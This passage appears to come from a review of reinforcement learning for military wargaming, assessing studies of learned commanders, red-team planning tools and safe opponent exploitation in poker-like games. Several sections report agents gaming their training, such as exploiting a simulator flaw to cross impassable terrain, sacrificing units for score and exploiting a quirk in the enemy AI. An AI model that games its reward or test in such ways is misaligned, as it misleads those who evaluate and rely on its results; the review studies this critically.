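In the *StarCraft II* version, one neural network commanded all of Blue, so this was single-agent reinforcement learning, not MARL. The agent earned 10 points for crossing the wadi and for each Red unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating across the wadi or losing a unit. It trained against the game's built-in AI. The researchers then ran 100 test battles and compared the results with those of a commander acting at random and a human who played 10 battles.

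The learned commander scored slightly higher than the human and lost fewer units. Ten battles by one player are weak evidence about human ability, particularly since the paper does not describe the player's experience. The researchers had also estimated how tough the units were, so an experienced officer's sense of what a tank company can survive might have been little help, or even a handicap.

Goecks and colleagues compared a learned commander with a rule-based one over 100 battles in OpSim. The rule-based commander followed doctrinal rules written by military experts. The learned commander had trained on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours.

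| Average losses per battle | Rule-based commander | Learned commander |
|---|---|---|
| Blue units | about 4 | 0.4 |
| Red units | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The learned commander attacked only with its tanks and armoured fighting vehicles and kept more vulnerable units out of the battle. An officer could follow that reasoning. But the published comparison covers only casualties, so it does not show which commander was better at reaching the objective. This matters because the learned commander was rewarded directly in OpSim for inflicting and avoiding losses, while the commander following doctrinal rules may have accepted losses to take ground.

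OpSim's interface allowed either a rule-based or a learning commander on each side, and the paper does not specify which kind of Red the two Blue commanders faced in these tests. The result concerns one learned commander, not a team of agents. Goecks and colleagues conclude that trained algorithms can significantly outperform both human and doctrine-based baselines, but this is true only of two different agents taken together, since neither was compared with both baselines.

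The researchers also found that early agents exploited a flaw in the simulator to drive armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. They warn that such behaviour often goes unnoticed during training and is discovered only when somebody examines what the finished agent does. Agents also sacrificed units for a higher final score, even though the reward penalised losses. Later work used TigerClaw to test how an enemy might deliberately mislead a trained AI commander.

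### Starting from doctrine

The Army laboratory also tried giving learning agents doctrine to start from. In *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) used RODE, a MARL algorithm that assigns roles to team members. Eight Blue infantry units fought eight Red ones on a small *StarCraft II* map with two hills. The game's built-in AI controlled Red, and sensors on the map alerted it when Blue approached.

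The doctrine was the single envelopment, in which one part of the force attacks from the front to hold the enemy's attention while the other goes around to strike from the side or rear. The researchers tried two ways of teaching it. In the simpler one, they split Blue into two groups of four, started them in different places, and left everything else to MARL. In the other, a fixed script also moved the two groups into position before the learning agents took over.

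They trained ten models for each version, each for a million steps. In the first three versions below, Red pursued only the group that had set off a sensor. In the last version, Red attacked both groups if either set off a sensor.

| Version | Average win rate | Average Blue losses, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| MARL alone, all eight start together | 70% | 2.4 |
| Two groups start apart | 91% | 2.1 |
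| Two groups start apart, with a scripted approach | 93% | 2.8 |
| Two groups start apart, and Red attacks both | 100% | 1.8 |

Three of the ten models trained with MARL alone learned to stay away from Red until time ran out, and won between 0% and 20% of their battles. They make the average losses for MARL alone look better than they should, because a force that never fights loses no units. The seven models that did fight usually lost more units than the models with doctrine.

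Changing the starting positions changed the tactics as well as the win rate. When Blue's eight units began in two groups of four, one group learned to set off a sensor, retreat and draw Red past a hill where the other group was waiting in ambush. The waiting group learned to avoid the sensors. This happened in seven of the ten models when Red ignored the hidden group, and in all ten when Red did not ignore it. When all eight units started together, no model learned to split into two forces and ambush Red. Nobody had told the agents to use an ambush, but starting in two groups made the tactic easy to find.

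The evidence that doctrine improves the win rate is weaker than the table suggests. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because Red behaved the same way in both. Results varied so much from model to model that the 21-percentage-point gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be luck. A split start may also just make the battle easier. The researchers could have separated the value of doctrine from that of a good position by testing other split starts that doctrine would not recommend.

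Red's AI also dealt with alarms in the order they arrived, and the best model trained with MARL alone exploited this. Its units set off a sensor, fell back, and arranged themselves so that Red chased the ones at the rear while the others fired at it. Basak and colleagues propose testing the agents against a Red that handles alarms in a different order. Without that test, it is hard to know how much of Blue's success came from sound tactics rather than from this quirk in Red's software.

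In a follow-up, *Doctrine Informed Maneuver in a Large Starcraft2 Environment*, some of the same researchers (Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues) moved to a simplified TigerClaw map about eight times larger, with 16 varied units on each side. They report that learning algorithms failed to find any useful strategy there, so they compared fixed rules for choosing targets instead of using MARL, again with the game's AI playing Red.

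Blue did badly when each unit attacked whatever was closest. It did best when its helicopters attacked Red's helicopters first and then its artillery, while Blue's ground forces fought Red's tanks and infantry. Blue won as many battles this way as it did when every unit followed the same list of priorities, and it had fewer losses. The paper does not state how many battles Blue fought with each strategy.

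Learning failed on this map, which is hard to reconcile with the success that Goecks and colleagues reported in TigerClaw. The two versions had different forces and rewards, and the follow-up does not name the algorithms that failed. One plausible explanation is that a single network commanding all of Blue has an easier task than many agents learning to coordinate. Whatever the reason, a good result in one version of TigerClaw may not carry over to another.

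### Red Force Response

A British tool called Red Force Response, which uses MARL, produced some of the highest win rates. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* (Chance, Pender and colleagues, published through NATO) describes the tool, which the consultancy Frazer-Nash developed for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The user enters a Blue plan, and the tool trains Red units with PPO to defeat it. Each unit acts on its own observations of the others. The aim is to warn Blue's planners about responses they may not have thought of.

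The first test was a coastal defence in *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial simulator from the same family as the one in the Mindgame tournament. Blue sent a frigate up the coast and advanced on land with two groups of tanks, always following the same plan. If Red did nothing, Blue captured the territory within an hour of simulated time. Red had forces that included a frigate and six F-35C jets, and its best chance was to concentrate its guided bombs on the tanks.

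The researchers trained three versions of Red. One received points for attacking and winning. Another received only a "curiosity" bonus, which was larger when a unit reached a situation the software had failed to predict. The third received both and won 85% of 500 test battles, clearly more than either other version. The version with only the curiosity bonus improved quickly at first but could not sustain a high win rate, probably because nothing rewarded it for sticking with a plan that worked.

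The second test used RET, a simpler simulator that Frazer-Nash built. Eight Blue armoured units advanced on two bridges, protected by six surface-to-air missile systems and four fighters. Red had a reconnaissance satellite with a ground station and twelve aircraft, including three for striking ground targets and four for attacking air defences. Red had to destroy Blue's armour before it took the bridges. The trained agents won 91% of 200 test battles, compared with 27% for a plan written by a person.

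Heat maps and replays showed that the Red aircraft waited at the edge of the missiles' range until all four could attack the air defences together, and the strike aircraft went in only then. Red's fighters also learned to shoot down the one Blue aircraft that threatened the ground station, which kept the satellite's reports coming. Chance and colleagues caution that a real Red commander might not accept the risks these agents took.

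The gap between 91% and 27% is large, but the human baseline is a single plan, and a more experienced planner might have written a better one. The paper also reports no tests against a Blue plan that the agents had not trained on. That matters less for this use, because Blue's staff know their own plan. A high Red win rate shows that the plan has a weakness, at least in the simulator, but it doesn't measure how well the same Red agents would do if Blue fixed that weakness.

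Checking whether a staff's corrections had created a new weakness would mean training again. Training and testing took about 16 hours for the air battle and 35 hours for the coastal one, on a rented cloud computer. A staff with a week to plan could repeat this several times, but one with only a day might have time for a single run and would have to trust its corrections without testing them.

*From Rules to Reasoning* (Straford, Reliford and Milligan) also reports that MARL outperformed scripted agents, in a game where two teams of three drones try to capture each other's flag. The researchers moved the obstacles between battles so that the agents could not memorise the map, and gave the agents a memory of earlier events in each battle. But the paper gives no win rates or numbers of battles, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

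### Choosing the best of several Red plans

Planners can also look for a damaging Red response without training any agents. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) with COA-Bench, a program that represents each plan as a list of actions with a few conditional branches. The program uses no reinforcement learning. The paper's title mentions multi-agent algorithms, but these "agents" are separate routines that propose or criticise plans.

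The researchers generated 50 artificial scenarios, including air-defence missions and a humanitarian evacuation. They fixed one Blue plan for each and created Red's responses in three ways:

| How Red chose its plan | Blue's win rate |
|---|---|
| One random plan | 92% |
| Highest quality score among eight random plans | 82% |
| Best combination of quality and agreement with doctrine | 80% |

Across 50 scenarios, Blue's wins fell from 46 to 41 and then 40. A planner who tests against only one enemy response will therefore tend to be too optimistic. That warning is useful even if the exact figures mean little. A simple formula decided the battles using each side's combat power, quality score and agreement with doctrine, and the researchers state that it is not a validated model of combat.

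The method for choosing Red's plan also has a limitation that follows from its scoring. Each plan receives a quality score, $q$, that rewards effectiveness and subtracts cost and risk. Blue's advantage is then

$$\text{Advantage}=\frac{q_{\text{Blue}}-q_{\text{Red}}+2}{4}.$$

Of eight Red candidates, the one with the highest $q_{\text{Red}}$ always reduces Blue's advantage the most, whatever Blue plans. Red is therefore picking a better plan in general rather than finding a weakness in Blue's plan. In the river example, this method would choose the same Red plan from the same candidates whether Blue intended to rush the bridge or take the ford.

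This also explains why the advantage fell steadily, from 0.516 with one candidate to 0.479 with sixteen. The best of sixteen random draws is usually better than the best of eight. A real enemy would presumably also do better with more time to plan, but a staff could not use these results to estimate how much better.

Vidra and colleagues also gave Blue a "council" of five routines, each covering one subject, such as intelligence or supplies. Other routines attacked the resulting plans, and the program revised the best two. Blue's win rate was again 82%. The revision barely reduced the pressure from Red's strongest response, and the measured improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

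The researchers' most practical finding may be a bug in their program, which stored a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed but never used it. They noticed because they kept the settings, generated plans and scores in files they could compare. A staff that saw only the final win rate could have concluded that framing made no difference.

### AGAMOTTO and the six-hour limit

A small unit in the field may have only a few hours to plan. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), an Army Cyber Institute project, tested whether reinforcement learning could produce a plan in that time. A squad leader would enter the mission, terrain and expected enemy position into a mapping application that the Army already uses. A simulator would then recreate the situation, train an agent, and send back a suggested course of action. Corbett set a limit of six hours and used a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000,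 because a unit might not have access to anything larger.

A friendly squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a model of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed. A single learning agent controlled the friendly squad using the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm. Corbett does not present the system as MARL. The agent received only the coordinates of its own position and its objective.

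Early attempts ran for more than eight hours and usually stopped at the maximum number of steps without settling on a policy. Corbett then ran a baseline version and four variations, all of which finished in time.

| Version | Training time | Average reward | Enemies killed per battle | Friendly losses per battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 229 minutes | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 155 minutes | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
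| Smaller learning steps | 209 minutes | 1.77 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter horizon | 212 minutes | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills or losses | 211 minutes | 2.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

None of the versions accomplished the mission. The three with the highest rewards killed nobody. Corbett concludes that pure reinforcement learning is probably not enough for planning at this level, and that the agent settled too early on a policy that was better only than the nearby alternatives.

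A more specific cause may be that the rewards made creeping towards the enemy for the whole battle almost as good as winning, and much safer. The agent received 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, 0.45 for each enemy killed, and 0.002 for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy. Without the curiosity bonus, it averaged 8.2 points and killed no one, so those points must have come from getting closer. A battle could last 5,000 steps, so approaching could earn up to 10 points. A perfect victory over ten soldiers earned 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, plus whatever the squad had earned on the way, but attempting it risked casualties.

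If that reading is right, the experiment is weaker evidence against pure reinforcement learning than Corbett's conclusion implies. A bonus based on the distance covered, instead of the number of steps spent covering it, would not have rewarded the squad for moving slowly. The agent might still have failed, because it had so little information about the village. But longer training alone would not have helped an agent that was already collecting most of the available points.

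Corbett proposes giving the agent the squad leader's plan as an example to improve on. The agent would then not have to search the village at random, but it might also stick to plans similar to the leader's. Corbett has not yet tested this.

### A hierarchy that lost to a script

More training and a larger system did not guarantee success either. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a doctoral dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, Black (2024) organised agents like a military chain of command in the Atlatl simulation. A commander assigned an area to each manager, a manager assigned an objective to its operators, and the operators moved and fired. At every level, the software could choose among several learned and scripted behaviours by predicting which would score best.

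Each side had between 9 and 27 units on a 20-by-20 hexagon board. Black ran 10,000 random battles for each arrangement against the same scripted opponent, Pass-Agg.

| Blue's controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| The Pass-Agg script itself | 94 |
| Three levels of scripts that concentrate on cities | −9 |
| The full hierarchy, choosing among learned and scripted behaviours | −949 |
| Three levels of learned behaviour only | −1,670 |

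The commanders and the operators had trained against Pass-Agg, so unfamiliarity with the enemy can hardly explain such a heavy defeat. Black suspects that the parts did not work well together because they had been tuned one at a time. Commanders and managers had also trained with scripted subordinates, then had to direct subordinates that behaved differently. This is another form of the problem of changing teammates, and it arose even though the levels learned separately. Black's system is hierarchical reinforcement learning with many units, but Black did not train its levels together, as the agents in a MARL team would be.

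Some of Black's learned behaviours were poor, but when Black tested only the commander level, the learned commanders beat the scripted ones. All the commanders still had negative scores. So an agent that does one job better than its predecessor can still make the whole force worse.

### Did any system infer an unknown opponent?

None of them did. The table below shows what each system trained against and what it faced afterwards.

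| Experiment | MARL? | Opponent in training | Opponent in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballard | Yes, with general-purpose algorithms | One fixed Blue policy | The same policy with random moves added |
| Goecks and colleagues, *StarCraft II* | No, one commander | The game's AI | The game's AI |
| Basak and colleagues, small map | Yes | The game's AI | The game's AI |
| Basak and colleagues, large map | No learning | None | The game's AI |
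| Chance and colleagues | Yes | The Blue side of each scenario | The same Blue side |
| Vidra and colleagues | No learning | None | One fixed Blue plan per scenario |
| Corbett | No, one agent per squad | An enemy squad at a known position | The same |
| Black | Hierarchical, levels trained separately | Mainly one script | The same script |

Only Ballard changed the opponent's behaviour after training, by adding random noise. The other learning systems show, at best, that an agent can find a good response to an opponent it has fought thousands of times. In the studies by Ballard, Chance and colleagues, and Vidra and colleagues, the side under attack was Blue, and the user already had Blue's plan or policy, so it did not have to be inferred.

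By contrast, Rucker and colleagues inferred a strategy from behaviour in their 36 firefights but did not train a force to beat it. The system the Army researchers proposed would need to do both, and mistakes in inferring the strategy would make the trained counter less useful. Suppose a classifier identifies Red's strategy correctly 72% of the time, as Rucker's did. If the chosen counter wins 90% of battles when the classifier is right and 30% when it is wrong, Blue wins 0.72 × 90% + 0.28 × 30%, or about 73%. A general-purpose policy that won 75% of its battles against every strategy would do slightly better without any intelligence about Red.

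## Does exploiting an opponent leave you exposed?

Usually it does, because a Blue policy that takes advantage of Red's habits becomes predictable itself, and Red can learn to beat it. Blue could instead play an equilibrium policy, which in a zero-sum game guarantees a minimum average result whatever Red does, but Blue would gain little from knowing how Red fights. Researchers have found several ways to get some of the benefit of exploitation while limiting the risk. They tested most of these methods on poker, where the same players can meet for thousands of hands.

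### Guarding two passes

Suppose Red can attack through a north pass or a south pass, and Blue has only enough troops to guard one. Blue holds with probability 0.9 if it guards the pass that Red chooses, and 0.3 if it guards the other. If Blue guards the north with probability $x$ and Red goes north with probability $y$, Blue's chance of holding is

$$H(x,y)=0.3+0.6\,[xy+(1-x)(1-y)].$$

With $x=\tfrac12$ this equals 0.6 for every $y$. Guarding each pass half the time is Blue's equilibrium policy, and no other policy guarantees Blue 0.6.

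Now suppose Blue learns that Red goes north 70% of the time. The table shows Blue's chance of holding both if Red keeps to this habit and if Red finds out what Blue is doing and always goes south.

| How often Blue guards the north | Red goes north 70% of the time | Red always goes south |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 66% | 45% |
| 100% | 72% | 30% |

For every percentage point that Blue gains against the habit, it puts 2.5 points at risk.

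No rule for choosing Blue's policy avoids this trade-off. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for matching pennies, which has the same structure as the two passes. The paper measures Blue's shortfall from the best it could have done had it known Red's true policy. If Blue fully trusts its belief about Red, it has no shortfall when the belief is right. When the belief is exactly wrong, Blue holds with probability 0.3 when it could have had 0.9, a shortfall of 0.6. Splitting evenly between the passes limits the shortfall to 0.3 in both cases. Rescaled to the two passes, the paper's result is that Blue's worst shortfall with a correct belief and its worst shortfall with a wrong one add up to at least 0.6. If Blue goes halfway from an even split to full trust, it risks a shortfall of 0.15 if its belief is right and 0.45 if it is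 wrong.

### How much do ten battles prove?

The 70% figure might come from ten earlier battles in which Red went north seven times, which is weak evidence of a habit. If Red chose by tossing a coin, it would go north at least seven times in ten with probability 176/1024, or about 17%. It would be equally likely to go south at least seven times, and Blue would see a habit in that too. A coin-tossing Red will therefore appear to have a habit at least this strong about a third of the time.

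If Blue sees a habit in Red's choices when Red is choosing evenly at random, Blue does no better or worse at first, because it holds 60% of the time wherever it stands. But it has left the south open, and Red may discover this.

An agent that acts on its best guess can open this gap on almost no evidence. Gallego and colleagues suggest that their method, which averages over the opponent's likely moves, could support a Blue fighter pilot in long-range air combat by learning the Red pilot's habits from after-action reports. In the two-pass game, this method makes Blue guard the north every time once it estimates that Red is even slightly more likely to go there. If the true probability is 51%, Blue gains 0.6 percentage points and puts 30 at risk.

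### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, build doubt about the opponent model into the game. Red must follow the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts Blue most. Blue can't tell which is happening. Blue's equilibrium policy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. At $p=0$ it is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. In their poker example, a player who has studied an old version of a program might expect the new version to play 75% of hands the same way, and want protection against changes in the other 25%.

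In the two-pass game, suppose Blue guards the north with some probability $x$ above one half. Compared with an even split, its chance of holding rises by $0.24(x-\tfrac12)$ if Red follows the 70% model. It falls by $0.6(x-\tfrac12)$ if Red is free, because a free Red goes south. Leaving the even split therefore pays only if

$$0.24\,p>0.6\,(1-p),\qquad\text{which means}\qquad p>\frac{0.6}{0.84}=\frac57\approx 71\%.$$

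Below that level, Red can offset the habit by going south often enough when it is free to choose. At exactly 5/7, Red goes north half the time overall even if it always goes south when free, since 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5.

Exploiting a stronger habit requires less confidence in the model. The threshold is 56% if the model predicts that Red goes north 90% of the time, and 91% if it predicts 55%.

If Blue starts out thinking it equally likely that Red tosses a coin or attacks in the north 70% of the time, seeing seven attacks out of ten in the north would raise its confidence in the 70% habit to 69%, just short of the 71% standard. Seeing eight would raise it to 84%. Both figures are too high, because they don't account for the possibility that Red has noticed its habit and is about to drop it.

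This game has only one decision, so above the threshold Blue should always guard the north, and below it Blue should split evenly. A 75% policy makes sense if Blue instead limits how much it is willing to lose. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its worst result is at most ε below the safe value. With a limit of 0.15, Blue can guard the north at most 75% of the time. The two ideas are closely related, because Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than a restricted Nash response. Restricted Nash responses were also much easier to compute. As of 2007, people had used ε-safe responses only in rock-paper-scissors.

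Johanson and colleagues tested restricted responses in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They built counters to seven poker programs, then played each counter against all seven and against a program that plays close to equilibrium. The table gives the results for three of the targets, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the target.

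| Target | Best response, against target | Restricted response, against target | Equilibrium program, against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |

The best responses were brittle. A60 was weak enough that the equilibrium program beat it comfortably, yet all six best responses trained on other programs lost to it. The restricted responses gave up much of the profit against their targets but rarely lost badly to other programs.

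Still, the equilibrium program averaged 56 without any information about its opponents, and three of the seven restricted responses averaged less. So a restricted response is worth using when Blue has good reason to think it is facing the target. Against any other opponent, the restriction mainly limits how badly Blue does.

The restricted responses still worked well when the opponent changed slightly. Two of the programs differed only in how long the algorithm that produced them had run. A best response built for one won about 30% less against the other than a best response built for that other program did. For restricted responses, the difference was about 5%. This is encouraging for military use, since a Red brigade will seldom fight exactly as modelled.

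The amount of data is less encouraging. Johanson and colleagues typically recorded five million hands to model each program. They played it against an opponent that called and raised at random, because matches against serious players revealed its habits much more slowly. Blue can't arrange such matches with a real enemy.

### Spending only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response puts some of Blue's guaranteed result at risk. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm once conjectured that exploitation always carries this risk. They then disproved the conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

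Their solution works like a bank account. Blue starts with an equilibrium policy and a balance of zero. If Red makes a move that is bad even against that policy, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift, Blue's expected result rises above the guaranteed value, and Blue adds the difference to the balance. Blue may then try to exploit Red, as long as it could lose no more than the balance. Over the whole series of battles, Blue's expected result never falls below what the equilibrium policy guarantees.

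In the two-pass game the balance stays at zero because Red cannot give a gift. A gift is a Red policy that is not a best response to at least one of Blue's equilibrium policies. Blue's only equilibrium policy here is an even split, which holds 60% of the time whatever Red does. Every Red policy is therefore a best response to it, and Red loses nothing by going north 70% of the time, or even every time.

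Suppose there is also a marsh between the passes, where Blue holds with probability 0.8 wherever its troops are. Red should never attack there, so an attack on the marsh is a gift. If Red makes this mistake once while Blue is splitting evenly, Blue's balance rises from zero to 0.2. In the next battle, Blue can risk that 0.2 by guarding the north with probability 5/6, which lowers its worst expected result from the guaranteed 0.6 to 0.4. Against a Red that goes north 70% of the time and otherwise south, Blue now holds 68% of the time. If Red goes north, Blue's expected result is 0.8 and the balance rises to 0.4. If Red goes south, the balance returns to zero. Blue calculates the balance from the probabilities it chose, not from whether it held the pass, so a lucky win doesn't count as a gift.

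Safe exploitation therefore gains from an opponent's blunders but not necessarily from its predictability, which is Red's only weakness in the example of the two passes. This makes safe exploitation a poor fit for the Army researchers' proposal to exploit an enemy whose doctrine makes it predictable.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gets further by allowing a small fixed loss. Its algorithm mixes an equilibrium policy with a learning policy. It gives the learning policy very little weight at first and doubles that weight each time the record shows clearly enough that the equilibrium policy is missing an opportunity. In the two-pass game, Blue would expect to lose at most one more battle in total than with an even split, however long the series. Against a Red that never drops its habit, the gains would eventually grow in proportion to the number of battles.

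"Eventually" can mean a very long time. For a series of 1,000 battles at the two passes, their formulas give the learner a starting weight of about 1.3%, which doubles only when the estimated missed opportunity reaches about 149 wins. Against a Red that goes north 70% of the time, the opportunity is worth 0.12 wins per battle, or 120 over the series. Blue would probably gain fewer than two of those 120 wins. The algorithm is close to the best possible for its guarantee, so most of the delay comes from allowing so little risk.

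### Acting only on confirmed habits

Other methods set a level of acceptable risk in advance but take that risk only once they have evidence. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, by Johanson and Bowling, applies a restricted response to each decision separately. Blue could then trust its model of how Red crosses rivers, which it has seen many times, while hedging against Red's night attacks, which it has hardly seen.

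Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, add a check on the finished policy:

1. Play an equilibrium policy and count the opponent's actions in each type of situation.
2. Treat a frequency as a habit only when its whole confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals allow for the fact that the agent keeps checking as data arrive.
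3. Build a model using the smallest version of each habit that the interval allows.
4. Calculate restricted responses to the model at several levels of trust.
5. Work out the worst possible result of each response against any opponent, and play it only if the loss is within a fixed budget.

The last step does not use the opponent model. If the model is wrong, the agent may miss out on profit, but it can't exceed its budget on average.

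Li and Huang tried this on 24 artificial opponents in Leduc hold'em, with 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. By the end of the matches, their agent had won 0.209 chips per hand more than an equilibrium player would be sure of, and its worst possible loss stayed just under the budget. A cruder agent with the same opponent model tossed a coin before each hand to choose between a best response and the equilibrium policy. It won slightly more, 0.227, but a well-informed opponent could have taken 2.04 chips per hand from it.

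The agent also played an opponent that showed a strong habit as bait and then switched to punish whatever the agent had learned. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

Exploiting an opponent can leave a player much less exposed in poker than in the two-pass game. A restricted response to one poker opponent that called too often earned 46% of the available profit with 6% of the best response's exploitability. In the two-pass game, earning 46% of the profit always brings 46% of the exploitability. A poker player makes many decisions and can punish some mistakes without becoming much more exploitable elsewhere. A battle also involves many decisions, so the two-pass game may overstate the exposure, though nobody has measured it in a realistic combat simulation.

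The main limitation is the amount of evidence needed. A best response made with full knowledge of each opponent would have won 1.169 chips per hand, more than five times what Li and Huang's agent won. Confirming that an opponent did something 28% of the time instead of 10% took on the order of 1,000 observations of that type of situation, but 800 hands supplied only tens. When opponents spread their mistakes over many decisions, with little in any one, the agent acted against one of 12 opponents after 800 hands and seven after 5,000.

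In a larger version of the game, three opponents played perfectly except for serious blunders in a situation that rarely came up. A best response would have won at least 1.3 chips per hand from each of them. The agent won nothing in 800 hands because it never saw enough examples of the blunders. An army might face the same problem if Red's worst weakness appears only when its headquarters is under attack.

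At the two passes, Blue would need to show that Red goes north more than 60% of the time. If Red is observed going north in 70% of battles, that takes about 80 battles with an ordinary 95% confidence interval, and more with intervals that stay valid when Blue checks the results constantly.

### Do the guarantees hold in a real battle?

Li and Huang can calculate the worst case in three milliseconds because their version of Leduc hold'em has only 288 decision situations. Texas hold'em with fixed bets has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so Johanson and colleagues merged similar hands to get a version with about 6 billion states. Their limits on risk are exact only in that smaller game. In OpSim, ten units have about 60 billion possible joint actions at a single step.

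Jeary and Turrini relax the standard so that it can apply to larger games, where nobody knows an exact equilibrium. Blue starts with its existing policy and only has to do no worse than that policy's worst case. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard, under which exploitation must not make a player more exploitable than it was at the start. Blue still has to know the worst case, and in a large combat simulation it can only estimate this using a trained attacker. If that attacker finds a loss of 0.15 where a better one would find 0.4, Blue will approve a policy it should have rejected.

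Some of the strongest programs for games with hidden information avoid this exposure by not trying to exploit their opponents. The system in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) plays at a superhuman level in a version of chess where players see only part of the board. It aims for an equilibrium and does not model its opponent, so a program designed to exploit weak players might beat them by a larger margin. Ganzfried (2025) judges in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited effectiveness in games with hidden information.

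The equilibrium guarantee also depends on the game being zero-sum. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning method for chess, Go and poker, notes that the guarantee means less in other games. Suppose Red could shell the town behind the two passes, which would cut Blue's chance of success to 0.2 wherever its troops were. Red would never do this because it wants the town intact, but the option makes Blue's worst case 0.2 under every policy. Always guarding the north therefore counts as perfectly safe, even though Red is likely to switch to the south and cut Blue's chance to 0.3.

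*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests a way to adapt restricted responses to such games. Each opponent follows the model with some probability, and otherwise does what is best for itself instead of what is worst for Blue. That would rule out the shelling, but it requires Blue to know what Red wants. As the missile team on the ridge showed, different aims can produce the same behaviour, so Blue could end up protecting itself against aims Red doesn't have.

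Finally, most of these methods need many battles. In the first battle, Blue has received no gifts and confirmed none of Red's habits, so under a cautious method it plays the equilibrium policy. Blue can use a restricted Nash response in a single battle, but its 71% confidence has to come from other evidence, such as Red's exercises or an earlier war.

Exploitation is safer in one respect when there is only a single battle. Exploitability measures Blue's loss to a Red that already knows Blue's policy, but Red may not realise that it favours the north or that Blue has noticed. Red then has no reason to switch, so Blue can guard the north and hold 72% of the time. The surprise won't last long if Blue gives every brigade the same trained policy, because fifty brigades fighting in the same week would give Red fifty observations of it. Red could learn even faster by practising against a stolen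 copy.

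## Do learned tactics carry over to new opponents and real conditions?

Learned tactics often don't carry over. The performance of agents that excelled in training has collapsed when the enemy acted more slowly or followed a different plan. Researchers call such a difference between training and use "distribution shift", and it can ruin a policy even when no enemy is trying to mislead it. Four changes can cause it, and they affect different parts of the game Blue trained on.

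| Change | What differs from training | Example at the river |
|---|---|---|
| New opponent | Red's policy, $\pi_R$ | The anti-tank team waits in the village, not on the ridge |
| New scenario or force mix | The starting positions, $b_0$, or the set of units, $N$ | Red has two anti-tank teams |
| Simulator error | How the battle unfolds, $T$, or what units can see, $Z_i$ | Tanks sink into a ford that the simulator treats as firm |
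| Evolving enemy | Red's policy, repeatedly | Red guards the ford after losing there twice |

An agent can cope with one of these changes and fail badly at another, so each needs its own test.

### A new opponent

Some evidence comes from CAGE Challenge 2, a computer security contest in which software defends a simulated network of 13 computers. The organisers supplied two scripted attackers. B-Line takes the shortest route to the most important server, while Meander explores each part of the network before moving on. The Cardiff team, which submitted one of the top entries, trained a separate policy against each attacker and used a hand-written rule to choose between the policies.

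King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, slowed both attackers by giving them a 50% chance of doing nothing each turn. They otherwise behaved as before. These attackers should have been easier to stop, yet in the worst case Cardiff's penalty grew by 1,982%, to about 21 times its original size. Against the slower Meander, Cardiff's rule picked the expert for B-Line. King and colleagues' own agent, which used a single policy for both attackers, scored 50% better against the slower B-Line than against the original, and about the same or slightly better against the slower Meander.

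The failure was in choosing between the experts, and any system that stores several counters and picks one during the battle could fail in the same way. For example, a Red brigade that is short of fuel might move so slowly that Blue's software mistakes its doctrine for another. Ballard found that making an opponent's moves more random had little effect, but Ballard's agents did not have to identify the opponent first.

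The same brittleness appears in simulated combat. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) tested agents trained with MAPPO and QMIX in SMAX, a fast simulator modeled on small *StarCraft II* battles. The agents won nearly every battle against the standard scripted opponent, but their win rate fell sharply when the researchers changed the opponent's strategy.

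### A new scenario or force mix

An agent can win battles without observing the enemy. Much of the research on team learning has relied on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity number. Such an agent can't react to anything, so at best it learns a sequence of moves, such as unit 3 stepping left at step 12.

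On several maps, these blind agents did as well as agents with normal observations. They failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. For most of a battle, the time step alone was also enough to predict QMIX's estimate of the team's prospects to within 5–10%.

Memorising moves worked because every battle on a map began with the same units in much the same places, and the enemy's behaviour varied little. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that, in a test on three maps, changing the built-in AI's difficulty level did not affect how the enemy behaved. The enemy units apparently followed one order throughout, to advance towards a fixed point and attack whatever they met, so an agent that beat the "very difficult" setting had beaten only that order.

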